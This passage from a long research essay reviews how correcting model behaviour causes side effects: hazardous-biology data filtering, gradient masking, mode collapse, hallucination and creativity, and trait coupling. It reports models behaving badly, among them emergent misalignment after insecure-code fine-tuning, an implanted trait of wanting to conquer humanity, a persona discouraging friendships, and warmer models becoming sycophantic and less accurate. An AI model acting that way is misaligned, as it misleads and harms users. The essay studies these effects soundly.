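O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first used a language model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 scientific papers on hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version ran flagged documents from the final stage through a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones were trained on some harmless documents more than once.

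The researchers had to fix the WMDP test before relying on it. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the biology questions, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

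The researchers looked for side effects by testing common sense, reading comprehension and 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, and found no apparent overall loss. This is good evidence that a model can lose a body of dangerous facts without losing unrelated abilities.

It is much weaker evidence about neighbouring subjects. The researchers tested harmless biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college questions, but they left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. CUT did the most damage in virology. Under this design, a loss there would not count as a side effect, although a medical student might well consider it one.

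To separate knowing facts from being able to use them, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also gave the models a passage containing the answer to each hazardous question. The filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about biology. Models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces, often failed even with the answer in front of them. The researchers point out that a company could therefore give trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the missing facts. However, the filter does little to stop an attacker who has the same documents.

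### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters also remove harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch nearly all hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid this waste by training on all the text and steering the unwanted knowledge into a small set of weights that they could later delete.

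Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. It treats the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject can change only the reserved weights.
- Some of the other text passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining text trains the whole network as usual.

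After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The second step protects the other abilities by training the network from the start to work without what will later be deleted. The massive activations described earlier became indispensable because the network had no such training.

The researchers tested the method by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

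On general subjects such as history and culture, both filters slightly improved the model, because it spent more of its training on those subjects. Gradient masking made it slightly worse, by about as much as cutting the training computation by 5 per cent. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, leaving out only the biology articles also made the model worse. Clumsy editing can't explain this loss, because nobody edited the model. Some of what a model knows about medicine evidently comes from biology articles, and we shouldn't expect any method of removing biology to preserve it.

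The model trained with gradient masking kept more of these neighbouring subjects than the model with the broad filter and, as intended, did worse on biology than either filtered model. Labelling errors help to explain this. A medical article may contain a good deal of biology, but a filter either keeps or discards the whole article. With gradient masking, much of the biology in an unlabelled article still ends up in the reserved weights, because the network already uses them for biology.

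The researchers measured this effect in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

An earlier experiment in *Gradient Routing* (2024) showed that rough labels could be enough. The researchers sent the training signal from 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to a reserved part of a 700-million-parameter model. After they deleted that part and briefly retrained the model on virology, its loss was 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology papers and 0.032 higher on educational web text. Newer work, such as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), applies a similar idea to models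 that already consist of separate "expert" networks.

Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, since their models were far smaller than commercial ones. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could answer questions or help with a task. If the method works at full size, it has one advantage over filtering, which is that a single training run produces both a model with the knowledge and one without it. A developer who wants to keep a full version for trusted researchers wouldn't have to train a second model.

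### Training on toxic text to make toxicity removable

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on data filtered for toxicity were less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. A company moderating a forum needs a model that recognises abuse but doesn't write it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They thought a model trained on few toxic examples would store toxicity in superposition with unrelated features, so removing the toxicity would damage those features. With more examples, the model might give toxicity a clearer, more separate direction. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature did overlap less with the others as its share of the training data grew.

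The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. To reduce toxicity, they steered 30 attention heads while the model ran. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one whose training data were 10 per cent toxic. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and a lower loss means the model predicts ordinary text better.

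| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

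Without steering, the model with toxic training data was more toxic than the clean model. With any amount of steering, it was less toxic. But medium and strong steering also harmed its general ability more than the clean model's, which is some evidence against the idea that its toxicity overlapped less with everything else. Perhaps a given strength of steering had larger effects of every kind on this model.

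It is fairer to compare versions with similar losses. The model with toxic training data and weak steering was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss. The advantage is less clear at higher steering strengths. With medium steering, the model with toxic data had about the same loss as the strongly steered clean model, but did far better on Toxigen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

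The benefit appeared with DPO, the form of preference training used in the refusal experiments, as well as with steering. After DPO, the model with 10 per cent toxic data scored 27.5 on Toxigen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions produced a much smaller difference. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10 per cent toxic data and rose again beyond that.

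This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments had different aims. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is meant to keep a model from learning things like how to modify a virus, so that it can't explain them from memory. The toxicity experiment aimed to change the model's behaviour, and a model may need a good representation of abuse for a developer to suppress it cleanly. However, that experiment used only one small model design, so the best proportion of toxic text for a large model could be quite different, or zero.

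### Nudity filters and human anatomy in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator that Stability AI released in June 2024, often produced grotesque bodies, most famously when asked for a woman lying on grass. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that some users blamed the company's censorship. They reasoned that a model learns anatomy from pictures of naked bodies, so removing those pictures from its training data keeps it from learning anatomy. Xataka On's *The 'Compact' Version of Stable Diffusion 3 Is Here* called such filtering a possible cause.

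In the statements that the press reported, Stability AI admitted that the model was poor but did not confirm this explanation. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*, the model had performed better than its predecessor in the company's internal tests, and its weaknesses included certain poses and words that were rare in the training data. In October, PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) quoted the company as saying the June release "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations".

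The company had been more specific about Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. When it announced version 2.1 a few weeks later, it said that its adult-content filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training images, and that it had made the filter less strict. This supports the users' suspicion that filtering harmed the model's pictures of people. But the filter had mistakenly discarded many harmless pictures of people, which explains at least part of the loss, so the case doesn't show that a model needs nude images to learn anatomy.

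For Stable Diffusion 3, a filter could explain why some poses were rare in the training data, but so could the way the company collected or captioned its images. Image models also make anatomical mistakes unrelated to nudity, including mistakes with hands, which appear in many pictures that a nudity filter would keep. Stability AI (2023) explained in a document submitted to the US Congress that its model had learned to treat a hand as a flesh-coloured object with "some number of appendages".

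The later success of version 3.5 doesn't settle the question, because more than the training data may have changed. A proper test would train one model on all the images, one without the nude images, and one without an equal number of images of clothed people in similar poses. If the second model drew bodies worse than the third, that would mean models learn something from the nude images that they can't learn from the clothed ones.

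## Training out erratic answers and the loss of variety

The closest real counterpart to Max, Asimov's robot sculptor, is a language model that goes through preference training. A base model is erratic. When asked for a story, it may write a striking one, wander off the subject or produce a list of titles. Preference training makes its answers more dependable but also more alike. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls this loss of variety "mode collapse" and mentions models that will not write poetry without rhymes.

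The quirk in this case is the erratic behaviour, and the ability is producing answers that are both good and varied.

### What preference training does to probabilities

A language model gives some probability to every possible reply. Preference training raises the probability of replies that earn a high reward, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance with KL divergence:

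KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Here q(y) is the old probability of reply y, p(y) is the new one, and the sum runs over all possible replies. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model puts more weight on replies that used to be rare. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p, q)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If r(y) is the reward for reply y, the average reward is Σ p(y) r(y), and we can rewrite the whole expression as

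−β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / (q(y) e^(r(y)/β)))

Now divide q(y) e^(r(y)/β) by its total over all replies, Z, to turn it into a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the expression becomes −β times the KL divergence between p and these probabilities. A KL divergence can't be lower than zero, and it reaches zero only when the two sets match, so the best choice is

p(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

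The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward / β).

Suppose a model ends a story with a wedding, a quarrel or a shipwreck. Raters prefer the wedding, so it gets a reward of 1, and the other endings get 0. With β at 0.5, the wedding's old probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39.

| Ending | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × e^(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
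| Wedding | 0.50 | 1 | 3.69 | 0.88 |
| Quarrel | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Shipwreck | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Before training, a user who asked for ten versions of the story had an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one shipwreck (1 − 0.8¹⁰). After training, the chance is 39 per cent, and the user would need about 46 versions to bring it back to 89 per cent.

Only the penalty keeps the model writing the other two endings. A model that always chose the wedding would earn the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence of 0.69 would reduce its final score to 0.65, below the 0.72 that the probabilities in the table score. If β were 0.1, the highest-scoring model would write a shipwreck about once in 55,000 stories.

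In this example, the shipwreck ending becomes rare because the reward favours the wedding, not because the correction is clumsy or damages the network. If all three endings had earned the same reward, their probabilities would not have changed. A developer could therefore lose a lot of variety by rewarding one good answer slightly more than others that are nearly as good.

### Better summaries, but less varied ones

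Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this trade-off in LLaMA-7B, an early language model. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a copy further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

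After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference.

The training also improved the model's summaries, as intended. GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries as better, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which the model had not trained on. In a separate experiment on following instructions, RLHF helped models handle the requests least like their training data. The researchers saw no meaningful loss of diversity in that experiment, but they suspect that their measures don't work well on longer answers.

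Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher values, which strengthen the penalty, made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse. According to the formula, a stronger penalty should instead keep a model closer to its old probabilities and so preserve its variety.

The formula describes the best possible result, which real training evidently did not reach, so some of the lost variety may be a side effect of the training method. Kirk and colleagues suspect that dependability and variety conflict to some extent, but that the methods of the time lost more variety than necessary. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the two main stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training, had different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its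 finished answers.

### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was well calibrated after pretraining, and post-training made it less so. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes the same tendency in RLHF models generally, with probability shifting towards the answers that were already more likely.

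An example with the formula shows why. Suppose a calibrated model is choosing between two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Because the model is calibrated, the first answer earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3. With β at 0.5, the best new probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16. The model's chance of giving the right answer rises from 58 to 64 per cent, because it picks the likelier answer more often. But it now puts 84 per cent on an answer that is right only 70 per cent of the time.

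The correction has made the model more accurate but its probabilities less well calibrated. This loss is easy to repair because the ranking of the answers hasn't changed. A developer can use a set of questions with known answers to measure how exaggerated the probabilities are, then adjust them.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks in which a player or writer benefits from being unpredictable. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct, and the other three came from a public recipe called Tulu, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning stage.

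In the first test, each model was asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained models' answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. People also commonly prefer 7, so post-training seems to have strengthened a preference that the base model had already picked up.

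When the researchers asked for ten numbers at once, the overall frequencies became more even. Some of the larger post-trained models beat the base model on this measure, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A truly random list of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats, as did the base model's lists, while the post-trained models' lists most often contained none.

Next, the models played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. The table gives net scores (the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost) for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

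| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone did the least harm here, and the recipes that also trained on preferences did more, as we would expect if rewards sharpen the probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as many human players are.

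Playing well against this opponent mostly requires being unpredictable, so the ability depends on the "quirk" almost by definition. Any correction that makes the model choose its moves more predictably will make it lose more. But if a developer lets the model call an ordinary random-number generator, the whole system can play perfectly, however predictable the model itself has become.

Poetry is a harder case, because a random poem isn't usually a good one. West and Potts asked the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model for four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, crowdworkers compared pairs of poems, using five from each model, to choose the most original, the most pleasant and their favourite. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, and a post-trained model always wrote the most pleasant. The favourite came from a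 post-trained model on three topics and from the base model on one.

The result fits the idea that training for dependability reduces originality, but the experiment was small, with 720 comparisons. The contest format also favours erratic writers because it rewards the single best entry. A model whose poems vary widely is more likely to produce an exceptional one, even if its typical poem is no better. In the contests for overall preference, the base model's poems had a median rank of only 10.5 out of 15. The base model might still suit a publisher who can pick one poem from a hundred drafts, but not someone who needs a single decent poem.

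### How alike the newer models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew wide attention to the problem by arguing that different models repeat each other as well as themselves. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. The paper reports that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers and taking the cosine between lists. For 79 per cent of prompts, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

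Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reanalysed 2,150 answers from the original project. The river was by far the most common metaphor in both sets, appearing in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and 90.2 per cent of the old. The weaver was one of many less common comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, rather than a second main cluster. It appeared in 13.6 per cent of the new answers and 3.3 per cent of the old.

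Their more serious objection is to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared its similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that, because they share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original paper, 61.2 per cent of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers were therefore still more similar than the new baseline, but by much less than they appeared to be against the original one.

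Neither paper has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human poets might often use the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The figures also describe finished models, so they can't show how much of the sameness comes from preference training and how much from the text the models learned from. The sameness persists in newer models. The average similarity among a single model's answers in the new tests was 0.805, in line with the original report.

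### Raters who prefer the familiar

Preference training could reduce variety even when no answer is better than another, if raters prefer what sounds familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this explanation, called typicality bias, which comes from the 2025 work that introduced the prompting method Verbalized Sampling. On this account, the preference data cause part of the loss of variety, known as mode collapse, so a better training algorithm alone would not eliminate it.

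The effect is easy to add to the formula. Suppose the three endings are equally good, but raters give each one an extra reward of α log q(y), which is higher for endings the old model found more likely. The best new probabilities are then

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α and β both at 0.5, the exponent is 2. Squaring the old probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The shipwreck's probability has almost halved, although nobody thought it was a worse ending.

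The poetry contests offer some support. The judges' overall preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Preference training uses the same kind of judgement, so training a model on these raters' preferences would do little to reward originality. But a pleasant poem isn't necessarily a familiar one, and West and Potts did not test whether raters preferred the poems to which a base model assigned the highest probability.

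### How much variety a prompt can restore

Verbalized Sampling tries to avoid the loss of variety without any training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of a single joke, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but even a typical list contains several different jokes.

Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request to list all the answers. It scored them by coverage, which rises as a model gives more of the possible answers to a question. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model giving up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.4 per cent and Verbalized Sampling 89.3 per cent. With GPT-4o and the same limit, the scores were 92.8 and 77.6 per cent. Both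 prompts ask for a list, so the comparison doesn't show how much a list gains over asking the same question repeatedly.

The metaphors about time contain some evidence on that. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the effective number of comparisons,

N = exp(−Σ s log s)

where s is each comparison's share of the total. If three comparisons are equally common, N is 3. (In the example of the story endings, N falls from 2.8 to 1.6.) Across all 750 answers, N was 6.23. But 132 of these answers, mostly from five of the models, offered a menu of several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, N was only 1.86. Of the 37 different comparisons in the whole set, 26 appeared only in menus. These models could evidently produce other metaphors but kept choosing the river when they had to settle on one, which suggests that much of the missing variety is suppressed rather than lost.

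Rewording a request for a single metaphor has less certain effects. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 12 topics. The one with the largest effect described the model as a poet known for startling images. It raised effective rank, which measures the number of independent ways in which each model's answers varied, from 17.4 to 28.9.

Some of that gain may be only stylistic. When a language model sorted the answers by their central idea, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers it could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers the model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. Those metaphors might be original or just obscure, and the researchers did not measure quality.

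These tests also don't compare the prompted models with their base versions. A prompt can restore some variety, but these results don't show what fraction of the original variety it restores.

Developers also need variety during training, because losing it limits the other abilities a model can learn. Under GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, because none is better than the average. *PRISM* (2026) warns that a model with collapsed variety keeps producing versions of one solution and stops improving. It proposes training models so that developers can call up different kinds of answer on demand, and reports that this preserved variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

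### Hallucination and creativity

Some researchers have made the stronger claim that a model's false statements and its creative ideas come from the same source. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck, who then led a machine-learning group at Microsoft, placed hallucination and creativity on one spectrum, with made-up facts at one end and new ideas at the other. He said of the new ideas, "It's good hallucinations, but still these are hallucinations." He thought it would be delicate to build a system that was creative and never hallucinated. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) likewise explored ways to put hallucination to creative use.

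If the claim is right, creativity depends on a quirk that nearly every developer is trying to remove.

Part of the claim's appeal comes from using the word "hallucination" very broadly. In the same conversation, Bubeck said he saw no real difference between a hallucination and a factual error, and he counted arithmetic mistakes as hallucinations too. One of his examples was GPT-4 giving the wrong gate for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport. A wrong gate number or a dropped digit is not imaginative, and it is hard to see what creative ability would suffer if a model stopped making such mistakes.

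Many false statements are also unoriginal. TruthfulQA tests whether models avoid wrong answers that sound right because people often repeat them. OpenAI's *GPT-4* reports that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, but much better after RLHF. The trained model chose common sayings less often. To avoid these errors, a model has to reject the most familiar answer, as a creative writer does.

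Post-training can reduce both falsehoods and originality. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that post-training improved the model's factuality, and West and Potts found that similar training made Llama's poems less original. But post-training changes many things at once, and these findings come from different models, so the results can't show that reducing falsehoods caused the loss of originality.

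*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) reports a better test, which reduced hallucination by three different methods and measured creativity each time. One method, Chain of Verification, has the model draft an answer, write questions to check its claims, answer them and revise the draft. The researchers expected such methods to make models less creative in general, because an unusual association can look like a hallucination.

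No general loss of creativity was found. Some methods for reducing hallucination raised divergent creativity, the ability to come up with many different ideas, and others lowered it. Convergent creativity, the ability to find a solution that fits a set of requirements, hardly changed. If hallucination and creativity were one faculty, every method that reduced the first should have reduced the second. The losses seem to come from particular methods, so a developer who sees creativity fall after using one has good reason to try another.

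The experiment doesn't rule out a looser connection. A model may use the same internal features to invent a town for a novel and a court case for a lawyer. The invented court case is a fault because the model presents it as fact, and a correction could target that claim without weakening the model's ability to invent. The correction might happen outside the model instead. Bubeck pointed out that a second copy of GPT-4 could check a summary against its source and immediately spot anything the first copy had made up. A developer could run such a check on summaries and legal research but not on fiction.

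## Correcting one trait of a model's character changes others

Training a model to drop an annoying tone can also change its opinions, its accuracy or how readily it agrees with people. The persona selection model suggests a possible reason. If training draws out a character that the model learned from text, the character's other traits may come with it.

Suppose half the characters a model has learned are warm and half are reserved. Of the warm ones, 60 per cent agree with a friend who is wrong, compared with 20 per cent of the reserved ones. If the model imitates both kinds equally often, then

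P(agrees) = P(agrees | warm) × P(warm) + P(agrees | reserved) × P(reserved)

which is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Now a developer trains the model until it is always warm. If the training works only by selecting among the characters, the model will agree with mistakes 60 per cent of the time, although no training example showed it doing so. Training it to be reserved would lower the figure to 20 per cent.

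The link between warmth and agreement in this example is only statistical. Warm people can disagree with their friends, so a developer could weaken the link by adding training examples in which they do. This would not help if being warm required agreeing.

The best-known example of a narrow change spreading is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mentions another result from the same line of research, in which training models on outdated bird names made them behave more generally as if they were in the 19th century. Both results fit the idea that training selects a character, such as a malicious programmer or a Victorian naturalist. But the researchers had no control over what the models'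 earlier training data contained about such people, so these results don't show where the links between traits came from.

### Linking two traits on purpose

Hahm and colleagues created their own links between traits. They invented three characters with two traits each, and had a language model write 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the text. Then they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of a character's two traits.

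To test for the other trait, the researchers asked each model ten relevant questions, ten times each, and had a separate model judge the answers. Neither reading the documents nor fine-tuning produced the other trait alone, but after both, it appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the model. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. A model that had read about Ducky and was then fine-tuned to explain science like a duck also began urging users to let their friendships lapse.

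In further experiments on Qwen, the researchers produced the other trait by different means. The table shows how often it appeared when they instructed the model to show the first trait, and the highest rate they reached by steering the activations towards the first trait. The last column comes from a test with a second set of documents, which linked the other trait to a third one (for Ducky, recommending whisky).

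| First trait | Other trait | Other trait, with an instruction | Other trait, with steering | Third trait, after fine-tuning on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 56% | 60% | 100% |
| Is interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 90% | 71% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 45% | 70% | 64% |

No document mentioned the first and third traits together, so a developer who found a model recommending whisky would struggle to trace the habit to its source.

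Editing one feature can damage another if their directions overlap, but this overlap doesn't fully explain these results. When Hahm and colleagues removed the other trait's direction from the steering vector, that trait still appeared in up to 60 to 80 per cent of answers. The two traits must be connected in some way beyond the overlap.

Training on a similar trait had much less effect. When Qwen learned to prefer cats or eagles instead of owls, for instance, it rarely came to like acacias. Across the three characters, the linked trait appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers after training on a substitute, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after training on the trait in the documents. This rules out a general effect of fine-tuning as the explanation. But the instructions for writing the documents made the links unusually explicit, specifying, for example, that anyone who prefers an animal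 other than an owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. Ordinary text rarely describes a character so explicitly, so links formed in pretraining may be weaker or less selective.

Hahm and colleagues could also separate linked traits. Before the final fine-tuning, they used an unlearning method to make the model less likely to give answers that showed the unwanted trait. The model still learned the wanted trait, and the unwanted one appeared in none of its answers. In these cases, the wanted trait did not depend on the unwanted one. The researchers point out that the method works only if the developer already knows which trait to remove.

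These experiments added traits to two fairly small models, whereas a correction removes a trait. The difference may not matter much in practice, because developers usually remove a behaviour by training the model to do something else, and the new behaviour may also be linked to other traits.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its commercial models picked up a much smaller trait, the habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

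OpenAI did not think this especially alarming at the time. But the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company found that mentions of the creatures were most common among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. For that personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor who used language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

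The instruction to be playful could not by itself explain why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher, and did so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

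OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as the model mentioned the creatures more often with those instructions, its mentions without them rose by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting rate. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

The company also described how later training could make the spread worse. Developers often fine-tune a model on its own answers. If a playful answer that mentions a goblin scores well, it becomes a training example, and the next round of training makes the model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

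OpenAI used three remedies:

- In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data.
- It added a written instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause.

The first remedy wasn't enough, because GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the Codex instruction that bans talk of goblins and other creatures, including real animals, unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

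Users who liked the Nerdy personality lost all of it, including the enthusiasm and the playful explanations, because of a tic in its vocabulary. OpenAI could perhaps have kept the personality and retrained it with a better reward, but its account doesn't discuss that option.

The account also includes no measurements of the models' abilities before and after the remedies. Nothing in the case suggests that a model explains code less well without mentioning goblins. But filtering creatures out of the data may also have removed some good explanations, and nobody outside the company can check. The written instruction is easier to test because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. Anyone could give GPT-5.5 the same programming tasks with and without the instruction and compare the results.

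### Warmer models make more mistakes

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) measured the side effects of making models warmer. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then used the rewritten responses to fine-tune five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

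The researchers compared each model with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions made more errors on all four sets, with an average increase of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on general knowledge (4.9 points). The paper's abstract and a summary by the University of Oxford (2026) give a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and kinds of question.

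The damage also depended on what the user said besides the question. The table gives estimates from several separate analyses.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| The user admires or defers to the model | 5.24 points |
| The user is sad | 11.9 points |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The user states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

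Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted something like this. In human conversation, people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns from human text may learn these habits together. The pattern in the table fits, because a kind friend might hesitate to correct someone who is sad and has a wrong belief. But agreeing with users can't be the whole explanation, since the warm models also made more errors on questions that contained no opinion to agree with.

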